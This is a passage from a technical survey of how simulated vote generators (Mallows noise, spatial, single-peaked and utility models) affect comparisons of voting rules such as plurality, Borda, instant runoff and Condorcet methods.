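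A comparison that draws votes from the Mallows model and scores rules by how often they recover the central ranking gives Kemeny a built-in advantage. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that Kemeny with random tie-breaking needs no more votes than any other rule to recover that ranking with a given probability.

### A noise model for other rules

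Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from existing voting rules and look for noise models that would justify them. They require voters to be independent and equally reliable, because otherwise every rule would have such a model.

Every positional scoring rule selects the candidate most likely to be the best under some model of how voters vote. Suppose that when A is the best candidate, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the ballot gives A. If voters vote independently, the probability of all the ballots together is proportional to 2 to the power of A's total score, so the candidate with the highest score is the most likely to be the best. For plurality with three candidates, each voter puts A first with probability 1/2 and each of the others first with probability 1/4, and the order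 of the lower places gives no information about who is best.

Under the Borda version, A comes first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. These are exactly the probabilities for the top candidate under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, so checking only how often voters recognise the best candidate can't distinguish the two generators. Voters order the other two candidates at random in the Borda version but tend to follow the central ranking under Mallows. This is the only difference between the models, and on profile Q it is enough to change the answer from B to A.

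Instant runoff is a maximum-likelihood rule under some noise model if the aim is to recover the whole ranking, but not if the aim is to find the winner. If 3 voters rank the candidates CAB, 4 rank them ABC and 6 rank them BAC, C drops out first and A beats B by 7 to 6. In a second group with B and C exchanged, A wins again. When the two groups are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A drops out first. A maximum-likelihood rule would still elect A, because the likelihoods of independent sets of votes multiply, so a candidate who is the most likely winner given each set is also the most likely given both. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same argument to show that minimax, Copeland, ranked pairs and Bucklin (which elects the candidate who first reaches a majority as lower places are counted) have no such noise model, either for winners or for rankings.

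Such results are easy to overinterpret. The noise model for instant runoff needs a series of penalties, each much smaller than the one before, and there is no obvious reason why voters' mistakes would follow that pattern. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) suggests that when only a contrived noise model supports a rule, a modified version of the rule might have a more plausible one. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model exactly when it maximises total utility for some utility function, so choosing a noise model is much like choosing how much each place on a ballot is worth.

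### Rules that recover the truth under many kinds of noise

Caragiannis and colleagues consider it too strict to require a rule to be the best estimator for one noise model. They instead ask how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking, and whether it would always do so with enough votes.

Under the Mallows model, the number of votes that Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs need to recover the true ranking with high probability grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The same holds for any other rule that returns the majority order whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking, and no rule can achieve slower growth. At φ = 0.5, each candidate beats the next one down by an expected margin of one third of the votes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then implies that 123 votes are enough for a 95 per cent chance of getting every majority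 right with 10 candidates, and 149 with 20.

Borda needs at most a polynomial number of votes to recover the true ranking. Plurality needs an exponential number because it ranks candidates by first-place votes, which the weakest candidates almost never receive. At φ = 0.5, the last of 10 candidates in the true ranking is placed first on one ballot in 1,023, and the last of 20 on about one in a million. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, find that the number of votes needed also grows exponentially when every voter approves the same number of candidates, whatever that number is.

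These figures are for the whole ranking and exaggerate plurality's weakness in an ordinary election. Caragiannis and colleagues mention earlier work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg, who studied votes about a single correct alternative and found that plurality was not far from optimal.

The differences disappear with unlimited votes, when all positional rules, Bucklin and all the majority-based rules above recover the true ranking. This holds under any noise that makes rankings less likely the further they are from the truth in swap distance. It also holds for two other common distance measures, the total number of places candidates have moved and the largest move by any one candidate. It fails for some others, including the Hamming distance, which counts the candidates who are out of place.

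In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah look for a rule that works for every distance. Within a very large family of rules they find only one, which returns the most common ranking on the ballots. This rule is of little use in most elections because there are too many possible rankings. Ten candidates, for example, can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so hardly any ranking will appear twice unless the electorate is enormous or the voters largely agree.

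In reply to Young and to Conitzer and Sandholm, this work shows that a rule doesn't need its own noise model to be a sensible way of finding the truth, and that a user with many votes can be wrong about the noise and still get the right answer. But the generator still influences a comparison of rules. If nearly every rule finds the truth given enough votes, that success can't be used to rank them. The results that do distinguish the rules, by how many votes each needs, assume Mallows noise, and Caragiannis and colleagues cite experiments in which people's errors were far from what the Mallows model predicts.

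The guarantees also assume that voters are independent, which Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call unrealistic when voters influence each other. Most importantly, they assume that there is a true ranking to recover. *Modal Ranking* acknowledges that this is arguable in political elections and recommends the approach for crowdsourcing, where workers estimate something that has a correct answer.

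### Mixtures

In a large election with one central ranking and φ below 1, majority cycles vanish and the usual rules all elect the same candidate. Positional rules also agree under some other structured generators. This convergence is reassuring when the goal is to find the truth, but it is a drawback when comparing rules. A mixture of Mallows models avoids it by using several central rankings. Each voter belongs to one of several groups, with given probabilities, and draws a ranking from that group's Mallows model.

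Suppose the three rankings in profile P are the centres, with 40 per cent of voters in the ABC group, 35 per cent in the CBA group and 25 per cent in the BCA group. If φ = 0.2 for all three groups, the expected shares of first places are 34.2 per cent for A, 33.5 for C and 32.3 for B. As the number of voters grows, the results become increasingly certain to match those in P: plurality elects A, instant runoff removes B and elects C, and Borda and the Condorcet rules elect B.

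With more noise within the groups, the rules agree again. At φ = 0.25, the three candidates have equal shares of first places. Between 0.25 and 1, B has the most first places and A the fewest, and all of these rules elect B. The rules therefore disagree only if the groups have different centres and the votes in each group stay close to its centre.

The guide by Boehmer and colleagues gives an example that produces a different kind of disagreement, with two equal groups that have opposite central rankings. All one-to-one contests and Borda scores are tied in expectation, so chance decides those results, as it does under IC. Plurality is more predictable. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the candidates at the ends of the central rankings each receive 35.7 per cent of first places on average and the middle candidate receives 28.6 per cent, so one of the end candidates wins in a large election.

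The number of groups in a mixture matters less than whether those groups disagree about the leading candidates. Ianovski and colleagues used a mixture that other researchers had fitted to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. As they added voters, every rule they tested converged on the same winner, fatty tuna.

Their artificial mixture, with two equal groups, φ = 0.5 and new random centres for each election, gave different results. One voter in ten was strategic, and they scored the winner by its average place in the voters' sincere rankings. With a single centre at φ = 0.5, plurality and other rules that favour the top places did best, because the leading candidate had enough first places to withstand strategic voting. Those rules did poorly with two centres. The best rule there was a version of Borda that gives points only for the top half of the ballot, along with approval of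 the top quarter when there were more than 30 candidates.

Mixtures make the problem with a fixed φ worse. As candidates are added, each group's votes become more alike relative to the number of candidate pairs, and Boehmer and colleagues note that groups with random centres separate more clearly. Rules may disagree more often in larger elections simply because the electorate has become more divided.

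## Spatial and single-peaked models

A spatial model builds rankings from positions. The generator places each voter and each candidate at a point in a space whose dimensions usually stand for political issues, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. The distance between a voter at v and a candidate at c is normally the straight-line one,

d(v, c) = √((v₁ − c₁)² + … + (v_D − c_D)²),

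where D is the number of dimensions. Voters who stand close together have similar rankings, so there is no need for a central ranking as in the Mallows model.

### An election on a line

Suppose nine voters stand at 10, 20, 30, ..., 90 on a left–right line, with candidate A at 24, B at 50 and C at 62. The midpoints between the candidates determine every ranking. Voters left of 37 prefer A to B, those left of 43 prefer A to C, and those left of 56 prefer B to C.

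- The voters at 10, 20 and 30 rank the candidates ABC.
- The voter at 40 ranks them BAC.
- The voter at 50 ranks them BCA.
- The voters at 60, 70, 80 and 90 rank them CBA.

Plurality elects C, with four first places against three for A and two for B. Instant runoff removes B and elects C by 5 to 4. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 6 to 3 and C by 5 to 4, and also wins under Borda.

On a line, an odd number of voters always produces a Condorcet winner, as long as no voter is equally far from two candidates. In any one-to-one contest, the midpoint between the two candidates splits the voters into two groups, each preferring the candidate on its side. The group that includes the median voter (here the one at 50) also includes everyone beyond the median voter, so it is a majority. The candidate nearest the median voter therefore wins every contest. Duncan Black published this result, the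 median voter theorem, in 1948.

In two dimensions, majority preferences can form a cycle. If three candidates form a triangle, voters in different parts of the plane can hold all six rankings, including the three that together make a cycle. But if voters are distributed symmetrically around a centre, as in a normal distribution, more than half of them lie on the centre's side of any line that misses it. In a large electorate, the candidate nearest the centre therefore beats all the others. Most spatial simulations use normal distributions, which is why they rarely produce cycles.

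### The modeller's choices

The modeller has to choose the number of dimensions, the distribution of the voters, the positions of the candidates and the function that turns distance into utility.

The spread of the candidates relative to the voters can affect which rules elect the most central candidate. Suppose the voters follow a standard normal distribution on a line and the candidates are at −a, 0 and a. With a = 1, the central candidate gets 38 per cent of first places and each of the others gets 31 per cent, so plurality and instant runoff both elect the central candidate. With a = 0.5, the central candidate gets only 20 per cent, because the other two are close enough to the centre to take most of the voters on either side. Plurality then elects one of the outer candidates, and instant runoff eliminates the central candidate first. Borda and the Condorcet rules elect the central candidate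 in both cases.

Borda can fail to elect the Condorcet winner when most of the candidates stand to one side of the voters. If the same voters choose between candidates at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the Condorcet winner is the candidate at 0, but Borda elects the one at 0.2, by an average of 2.42 points per voter to 2.39. The candidate at 0.2 beats each of the three candidates further right by a wider margin than the candidate at 0 does, and so gains more points against them. The result depends on which points on the line have a candidate. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, show that the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide on a line if every point is available, but almost always differ in more dimensions.

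The utility function doesn't affect voters' rankings, provided utility always falls with distance, but it affects total utility. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* mentions linear, square-root and logarithmic versions. Suppose two voters stand at 0 and one at 10. The total distance to the voters is 10 for a candidate at 0 and 14 for a candidate at 4, so the first has the higher total utility if utility falls in proportion to distance. If utility falls with the square of distance, the totals of the squared distances are 100 and 68, so the second has the higher total utility.

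Approval ballots can change too. If voters approve every candidate who is at least as good as their average, the voter at 30 in the nine-voter election approves only A under the linear function but both A and B under the squared one.

The shape of the voter distribution also affects how well Condorcet rules do on utility. If voters are equally spread in every direction, the candidate nearest the centre is both the Condorcet winner and the candidate with the highest total utility. *Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models*, a page on a site that promotes range voting, calls this an artefact of exact symmetry that disappears with even a slight departure from it. When voters differ more on one issue than another, for example, a candidate who is off-centre on the more divisive issue can have a higher total utility than a rival slightly nearer the centre.

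### Chamberlin and Cohen's comparison

In *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, Chamberlin and Cohen (1978) compared how often four rules elect the Condorcet winner under impartial culture (IC) and in a spatial model. Each election had four candidates and either 21 or 1,000 voters.

Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, describes their generator. Each voter had a position on four issues. The first position came from a standard normal distribution, and each later one was the previous position plus new noise, rescaled to keep the variance at 1. This made positions on different issues correlated, with coefficients from 0.28 to 0.83. The candidates' positions came from the same procedure, with a low, medium or high spread. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* gives these as 0.4, 1 and 1.5 times the voters' spread.

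The table shows the Condorcet efficiencies with 1,000 voters, in per cent.

| Rule | IC | Low spread | Medium spread | High spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| Instant runoff | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

Instant runoff falls from first place under IC to third in all three spatial settings. Borda and Coombs also change places when the spread is low. With 21 voters, instant runoff again beats Borda under IC (92 to 86 per cent) and loses to it in every spatial setting, but by smaller margins. At low spread, instant runoff scores 72 per cent with 21 voters instead of 32.

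The low-spread elections show the same squeeze on central candidates as the example with a = 0.5. With 1,000 voters, plurality elected the candidate nearest the centre in 23 per cent of these elections and the candidate furthest from it in 38 per cent. Borda elected the nearest candidate in 81 per cent.

Hayes considers the correlations between issues arbitrary and doubts that the spatial results generalise well.

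### Merrill's comparison

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, tested seven rules with random preferences and in spatial models. He drew voters and candidates from multivariate normal distributions and more systematically varied the numbers of voters, candidates and dimensions, the correlation between issues and the relative spread of the candidates. One of the seven rules was Black's, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner.

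Merrill's utility measure differs from utilitarian efficiency as defined in the first section. It puts the winner's average utility on a scale where a candidate picked at random is 0 and the best candidate is 100. A rule that does worse than random selection gets a negative score.

The table gives results for five candidates and uncorrelated issues from Merrill's 1988 book, as reprinted by Accurate Democracy. Each cell gives the Condorcet efficiency, then the utility score. A spread of 1 means that the candidates are as widely spread as the voters, and a spread of 0.5 means that they are half as widely spread.

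| Rule | Random preferences | 2 issues, spread 1 | 4 issues, spread 1 | 2 issues, spread 0.5 | 4 issues, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 98 |
| Coombs | 90 / 87 | 95 / 96 | 97 / 98 | 90 / 92 | 94 / 94 |
| Borda | 85 / 95 | 89 / 98 | 92 / 99 | 86 / 96 | 88 / 99 |
| Instant runoff | 88 / 82 | 83 / 91 | 97 / 98 | 38 / 52 | 72 / 82 |
| Two-round runoff | 82 / 81 | 79 / 88 | 96 / 98 | 39 / 48 | 62 / 75 |
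| Approval | 67 / 90 | 81 / 97 | 84 / 98 | 75 / 95 | 82 / 98 |
| Plurality | 60 / 70 | 61 / 74 | 81 / 93 | 27 / 22 | 42 / 52 |

Accurate Democracy also gives results for four settings in which the issues are correlated. Across all eight spatial settings, several pairs of rules change places on Condorcet efficiency:

- Instant runoff beats Borda with random preferences, but Borda leads in seven of the eight spatial settings. The exception is four uncorrelated issues with spread 1.
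- Instant runoff beats approval with random preferences and whenever the spread is 1, but loses to it whenever the spread is 0.5.
- The two-round runoff beats approval with random preferences and in three of the four settings with spread 1, but loses in the other five.

Knowing only that a model is spatial is not enough to predict how the voting rules will rank. Halving the candidates' spread lowers instant runoff's score by 45 percentage points with two uncorrelated issues, while moving from random preferences to a spatial model with spread 1 lowers it by only 5.

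The utility scores give a much more stable ranking. In all nine settings, the order from best to worst is Borda, Black, approval, Coombs, instant runoff, two-round runoff and plurality, with some ties but no reversals. But the gaps vary greatly. With two correlated issues and spread 0.5, plurality scores −1, slightly worse than choosing a candidate at random.

This order depends on the number of candidates. Hayes reports Merrill's results for 25 voters with random preferences. On utility, approval scores slightly higher than Borda with three candidates (95.4 to 94.8) but much lower with ten (87.0 to 95.9). Plurality has a higher Condorcet efficiency than approval with three candidates (79.1 to 76.0 per cent) but a lower one with ten (42.6 to 61.3 per cent).

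Merrill also concludes that candidates who want to win under plurality or either runoff rule have no reason to converge on the median voter, since rivals on both sides take votes from central candidates. If candidates respond to the voting rule, their spread should differ between rules, but the simulations use the same candidates for every rule. Instant runoff's very low scores at spread 0.5 may therefore describe elections that its incentives would make less common.

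### The Walsh and Conitzer generators

A one-dimensional spatial model always produces single-peaked preferences, but a modeller can also draw single-peaked rankings directly, using only a left-to-right order of the candidates and no positions or distances. With m candidates, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked, or 16 out of 120 with five candidates. Fixed positions on a line allow at most 11 of those 16, because the ten midpoints between pairs of candidates divide the line into at most 11 segments, each with a single ranking.

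Toby Walsh's generator gives every single-peaked ranking of m candidates the same probability, 1/2^(m−1). A program can build such a ranking from the bottom up by tossing a coin to decide which of the two candidates at the ends of the axis comes last, then repeating this with the remaining candidates.

The Conitzer generator, named after Vincent Conitzer, builds each ranking from the top down. It picks the voter's favourite uniformly at random, then repeatedly adds the nearest unranked candidate on the left or the right, each with equal probability. Once one side runs out, it adds the remaining candidates in order.

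With three candidates in the order A, B, C, Walsh gives ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA a probability of 1/4 each. Conitzer gives ABC and CBA 1/3 each, and BAC and BCA 1/6 each. B is therefore the favourite of half the voters under Walsh and a third under Conitzer.

The difference grows with more candidates. The table shows the expected results for five candidates in the order A, B, C, D, E.

| | A or E (each) | B or D (each) | C |
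|---|---|---|---|
| First places, Walsh | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| First places, Conitzer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| In the top two, Walsh | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |
| In the top two, Conitzer | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Borda points per voter, Walsh | 0.94 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Borda points per voter, Conitzer | 1.40 | 2.30 | 2.60 |

The Walsh model resembles a spatial model in which voters stand on a line, most of them near the middle candidate. The Conitzer model resembles one in which voters are spread evenly among the candidates. Choosing between them is therefore similar to choosing the relative spread in Merrill's model.

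### Convergence on the median candidate

Mousseau and colleagues analysed which candidates win under these two generators as the number of voters grows. Because both generators treat left and right symmetrically, the middle candidate is the Condorcet winner in a large electorate when the number of candidates is odd. When it is even, the two middle candidates are tied in expectation. The question is which positional rules also elect the middle candidate.

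Under the Walsh model, nearly all positional rules converge on the middle candidate, or the middle pair. A positional rule does so if and only if it gives first place more points than the place just below the middle of the ballot. With five candidates, first place must be worth more than fourth. Borda and plurality meet this condition, as does approval of each voter's top two or three. Anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, does not.

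Fewer rules converge under the Conitzer model. With five candidates, a rule converges only if the drop in points from second place to fourth is less than five times the drop from third to fourth. Borda meets this condition, but plurality and approval of the top two do not. Under plurality, all five candidates have the same expected number of first places, so the winner is random. Approval of the top two favours B and D, because voters whose favourite is A must rank B second and voters whose favourite is E must rank D second.

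These results determine the rules' Condorcet efficiencies in very large elections. The table gives the limiting efficiencies for five candidates, in per cent, with ties broken at random. The instant-runoff figures come from following the eliminations from the same starting shares.

| Rule | Walsh | Conitzer |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100 | 100 |
| Approval of top three | 100 | 100 |
| Instant runoff | 100 | 37 |
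| Anti-plurality | 33 | 33 |
| Plurality | 100 | 20 |
| Approval of top two | 100 | 0 |

The Walsh and Conitzer generators both produce only single-peaked preferences, and both are uniform in some sense. A researcher who used only Walsh would conclude that plurality is as good as Borda at electing Condorcet winners, but with Conitzer would find that plurality does no better than picking one of the five candidates at random.

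Mousseau and colleagues also ask whether any single-peaked generator treats all candidates equally. The Conitzer generator does so for plurality but for no other positional rule, and the Walsh generator does so for none. For Borda, the only such generator gives half the voters the left-to-right order and the other half its reverse. For a rule in which voters approve their top k candidates, such a generator exists only if k divides the number of candidates.

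The convergence is fast. Let g be the gap between the expected scores of the winner and the runner-up, per voter, as a fraction of the difference between the rule's highest and lowest points. The published bound on the probability that the expected winner wins is

P ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−n·g²/2),

where n is the number of voters. For plurality with five candidates under Walsh, g is 1/8, and 600 voters give a probability of at least 98 per cent. For Borda under Conitzer, 2,000 voters give 99 per cent. The proof actually requires multiplying the exponential term by m − 1, the number of rivals, which lowers the guarantees to 93 and 97 per cent. This correction matters little in practice, since both are very cautious. A normal approximation puts plurality's chance of electing C with 600 voters above 99.9 per cent.

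### Agreement under Mallows and urn models

Mousseau and colleagues prove that the rules that agree in large Mallows elections also agree in large elections from any other generator in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a central one.

Their bound on the speed of convergence is too loose to be useful here. With three candidates and φ = 0.1, it takes two million voters for the bound to guarantee agreement with probability 0.92, even though 90 per cent of voters put the same candidate first. That calculation leaves out the normalising constant Z, and including it lowers the guarantee to 0.77.

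Mousseau and colleagues give lower bounds on the probability of agreement in urn elections, where agreement need not become certain. With three candidates and α below 2/3, all positional rules agree in a large election with probability at least 1/2, and plurality and Borda agree with probability at least 3/4. With four candidates and α below 1/6, the bounds are 1/4 and 3/5. They also prove that some disagreement persists between any two different positional rules when each draw adds fewer than four extra copies.

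### Small differences between scores

When a criterion depends only on who wins, as Condorcet and utilitarian efficiency do, two rules that pick the same winner in 99 per cent of elections can't score more than one percentage point apart.

Suppose that only the first rule succeeds in 0.8 per cent of elections and only the second in 0.2 per cent, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Under a generator where the rules disagree in 30 per cent of elections, with successes split in the same 4-to-1 ratio, the gap would be 18 points. The first rule has the same advantage in both cases when the choice between them matters, but the second generator produces such elections more often. A study that reports a small gap should therefore also report how often the winners differed.

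Mousseau and colleagues give a similar warning about tests of the majority criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate whom a majority puts first. Under a single-peaked generator, two rules may violate it equally often just because they nearly always elect the same candidate. Under IC, all positional rules agree in only about 53 per cent of large three-candidate elections.

The rules agree under the Walsh model because it gives all single-peaked rankings equal weight, which puts the middle candidate well ahead. Single-peakedness alone is not enough to produce this agreement. Profile P in the first section is single-peaked, yet plurality, instant runoff and Borda each elect a different candidate. If a generator drew voters from a population with the same shares as P, the rules would become more likely to disagree in this way as the electorate grew.

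### Candidates who never come last

One-dimensional models have the awkward property that only the two end candidates can come last on any ballot. More generally, with m candidates, the one in position j from the left can't be ranked lower than place j or place m − j + 1, whichever is further down. With five candidates, for example, no voter ranks the middle candidate below third.

Single-peaked preferences help some rules more than others. Borda never gives the middle candidate a below-average score, however voters are distributed across the single-peaked rankings. Anti-plurality ties all the interior candidates because no voter ranks them last. Coombs always elects the Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. It only removes candidates at either end of the remaining candidates, and if the Condorcet winner is at one end, a majority ranks that candidate first and the candidate at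 the other end last.

Real voters may well put a centrist last, perhaps because of a scandal, a poor record or dislike of the candidate's party. Mousseau and colleagues accept that single-peaked generators are far from a perfect match for real data, but consider them much more realistic than IC.

Adding dimensions relaxes the restriction on which candidates can come last. A voter can rank a candidate last only if that candidate is at a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the candidates. In two dimensions, this rules out any candidate inside a triangle formed by three others. But five candidates in four dimensions are all at corners, unless their positions happen to line up in a special way. Coombs did slightly better in Merrill's simulations with four uncorrelated issues than with two, so its high scores in those simulations can't be due only to some candidates never coming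 last.

Another remedy is to let some voters' rankings depart from the line, but the result depends on how they depart. If a fifth of the voters choose rankings uniformly at random, every candidate gains the same expected score from them, so the median candidate remains the expected winner under the same rules as before, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose instead that a fifth of the voters in a five-candidate Walsh election move C to last place and leave the rest of their ranking unchanged. C is still the Condorcet winner, with an expected 55 per cent of the vote against either B or D. Plurality still elects C, who has 30 per cent of first places, while B and D have 28.75 per cent each. But Borda now elects B or D, who average 2.64 points each to C's 2.50. In a large electorate, plurality therefore has a Condorcet efficiency near 100 per cent and Borda near zero, whereas Borda has the higher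 efficiency under the Conitzer generator.

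## Adding utilities to rankings

Utilitarian efficiency depends on utilities, which rankings do not contain. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC might like B almost as much as A, or barely more than C, and the ballot is the same either way. A simulation therefore has to add utilities, and its results depend on how it does so.

### Three sources of utilities

The simplest method draws each voter's utility for each candidate independently from a single distribution, then ranks the candidates by utility. Every ranking is equally likely, so the profiles follow impartial culture (IC). A variant starts with rankings from any generator and adds utilities that match them. For their IAC elections, Green-Armytage and colleagues drew three numbers from a standard normal distribution for each voter and assigned the highest to the voter's first choice, the next to the second and the lowest to the third.

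In a spatial model, a voter's utility for a candidate is usually the negative of the distance between them. Voters who are close to each other therefore have similar utilities for any given candidate, and a candidate near the centre of the electorate tends to have a high total utility.

The third source is surveys. The American National Election Studies, for example, ask respondents to rate politicians from 0 to 100. These are real opinions about real politicians, and respondents have no obvious reason to misreport them. But one person's 80 may express the same liking as another's 60, and adding the ratings still gives the 80 more weight. Green-Armytage and colleagues do not know how comparable the ratings are, but they point out that the other methods also rely on assumptions that nobody can verify.

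### The best rule for independent utilities

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, ask which rule is best if it can use only rankings and all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution. The best rule is the one whose winner has the highest expected total utility, given the ballots. They find it as follows:

1. A voter's utilities are independent of everyone else's, so the other ballots give no information about them.
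2. All candidates' utilities come from the same distribution, so a voter's expected utility for a candidate depends only on the candidate's place on that voter's ballot. With m candidates, the expected utility of first place, e₁, is the average value of the highest of m draws. The expected utility of second place, e₂, is the average value of the second highest, and so on down to eₘ.
3. If n₁ voters put a candidate first, n₂ put the candidate second, and so on, the candidate's expected total utility is n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + … + nₘeₘ.

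This sum is a positional score, so the best rule is the positional rule that gives each place its expected utility. No other rule based on rankings, including any Condorcet rule, can achieve a higher expected total. Scaling first place to 1 and last place to 0 does not change the winner, and gives place j the weight

w_j = (e_j − eₘ)/(e₁ − eₘ).

With three candidates, only the weight of second place remains to be found.

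- If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected values are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Second place has a weight of 1/2, which is Borda.
- An exponential distribution with mean 1 produces many low utilities and a few high ones. The lowest of three draws averages 1/3, the middle one is 1/2 higher on average, and the highest is another 1 higher. The expected values are therefore 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3, and second place has a weight of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.
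- Subtracting each exponential draw from a constant reverses the skew. The larger gap is now between second and last place, so second place has a weight of 2/3.

The same ballots can produce a different winner under each of these weights. For example, suppose 33 of 100 voters rank the candidates ACB, 16 ABC, 37 BCA and 14 CBA.

| Distribution of utilities | Weight of second place | A | B | C | Winner |
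|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/3 | 49 | 47 | 37.3 | A |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 49 | 52 | 49 | B |
| Reversed exponential | 2/3 | 49 | 57 | 60.7 | C |

Apesteguia and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. The best rule leans towards plurality if low utilities are more common than high ones throughout the range, because a voter's favourite then tends to stand out. It leans towards anti-plurality if high utilities are more common, because the least-liked candidate then tends to stand out.

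With three candidates, every symmetric distribution of utilities gives Borda's weights, but with more candidates, some give different weights. For five candidates, normally distributed utilities give second, third and fourth place weights of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29, compared with Borda's 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If voters either love or hate each candidate, with equal probability, the weights are close to 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17.

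The best weights also depend on whose utility matters. With three candidates and uniformly distributed utilities, Apesteguia and colleagues' approximate formulas give second place a weight of 3/4 when the aim is to help the worst-off voter and 1/4 when it is to help the best-off. The exact optimal rule for either aim may not be positional.

Maximising expected total utility also differs slightly from maximising utilitarian efficiency, which measures only how often the candidate with the highest total utility wins. The candidate with the highest expected total is not always the one most likely to have the highest actual total.

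### Weber's and Bordley's comparisons

Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978) compared rules by their "effectiveness", a utility score on the same kind of scale as Merrill's, with 0 for a random candidate and 100 for the best. Weber drew utilities independently from a uniform distribution. Hayes reports that, for large electorates with m candidates, effectiveness is √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality. Between three candidates and ten, Borda's score rises from 86.6 to 95.3 per cent, while plurality's falls from 75 to 49.8 per cent.

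Borda improves because, when there are many candidates and utilities are drawn from a known distribution, a candidate's rank closely predicts its utility. In a field of 100, a voter's 20th choice has a utility of about 0.8 for that voter, give or take 0.04. This precision comes from the assumption that every voter's utilities follow the same distribution, but a real voter might find 90 of the 100 candidates equally bad.

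Approval scored 87.5 per cent with three candidates, slightly more than Borda. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only rules based on rankings. Approval ballots add some information about strength of preference, because they show whether a voter's second choice is closer to the first or the last.

Weber's measure can also show how much the wrong weights reduce a positional rule's effectiveness. In a large electorate with independent utilities, effectiveness is the correlation between the points a voter gives a candidate and the voter's utility for that candidate, each measured from the voter's average across the candidates. The table gives effectiveness for three candidates, in per cent.

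| Rule (weight of second place) | Exponential | Uniform | Reversed exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (0) | 72.2 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Positional (1/3) | 76.4 | 85.0 | 70.9 |
| Borda (1/2) | 75.0 | 86.6 | 75.0 |
| Positional (2/3) | 70.9 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| Anti-plurality (1) | 57.7 | 75.0 | 72.2 |

The skew determines which rule comes first and whether plurality beats anti-plurality. But Borda is never more than 1.4 points behind the best rule, and it beats both plurality and anti-plurality in every column. Borda is therefore a safe choice among these rules when the distribution is unknown, as long as the utilities are independent.

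*A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation* (Bordley, 1983) relaxed that condition. Green-Armytage and colleagues report that Bordley used uniform and normal distributions and allowed voters' preferences to be correlated. He compared six rules and concluded that approval voting seemed a good choice for mass elections. His follow-up, *A precise method for evaluating election schemes* (Bordley, 1985), refined the measures and found that Borda did best in general circumstances, followed by Copeland, approval and what he calls majority rule.

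### Correlated utilities

The theorem does not apply to spatial models, because other voters' ballots can help show how much a voter likes a candidate. Suppose voters are evenly spread along a line from 0 to 100, with A at 20, B at 50 and C at 70. Then 35 per cent of voters rank the candidates ABC, 10 per cent BAC, 15 per cent BCA and 40 per cent CBA. Anyone who knows how the voters are spread can infer from these percentages that the midpoints between the candidates are at 35, 45 and 60, which is possible only if the candidates are at 20, 50 and 70. The rankings therefore determine every candidate's total utility, but a positional rule does not use most of this information.

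A single weight for second place doesn't fit these voters either. The voter at 10 is 10 units from A, 40 from B and 60 from C. On a scale where this voter's first choice is worth 1 and the last is worth 0, B is worth 20/50, or 0.4. B is also the second choice of the voter at 90, but is worth 0.6 to that voter.

When a large electorate is spread symmetrically along a line, the Condorcet winner also has the highest total utility, and positional rules sometimes fail to elect that candidate. In their one-dimensional simulations, Green-Armytage and colleagues found that every positional rule had lower utilitarian efficiency than the Condorcet rules.

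Survey ratings also violate the theorem's premise. Some politicians are more popular than others, so their ratings don't come from the same distribution, and people who like one politician often like that politician's allies. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a positional rule will do best, though one still may, as Borda did among the ranking-based rules in the German data.

Green-Armytage and colleagues object that the theorem's assumptions imply IC, which is unrealistic. This is true of the theorem as stated, but the same argument works for other distributions of rankings. It requires only that, given all the rankings, a voter's expected utility for a candidate depends only on where that voter ranks the candidate. This holds in their own IAC elections, where they sorted independent normal draws to match each ranking. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, Borda must have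 the highest expected total utility of any ranking-based rule in those three-candidate elections.

The same would happen if a researcher attached utilities in this way to Mallows rankings or real ballots. More realistic rankings would not make the result more informative about which rule maximises expected utility, because the method of adding utilities already determines the answer.

### Worst-case utilities

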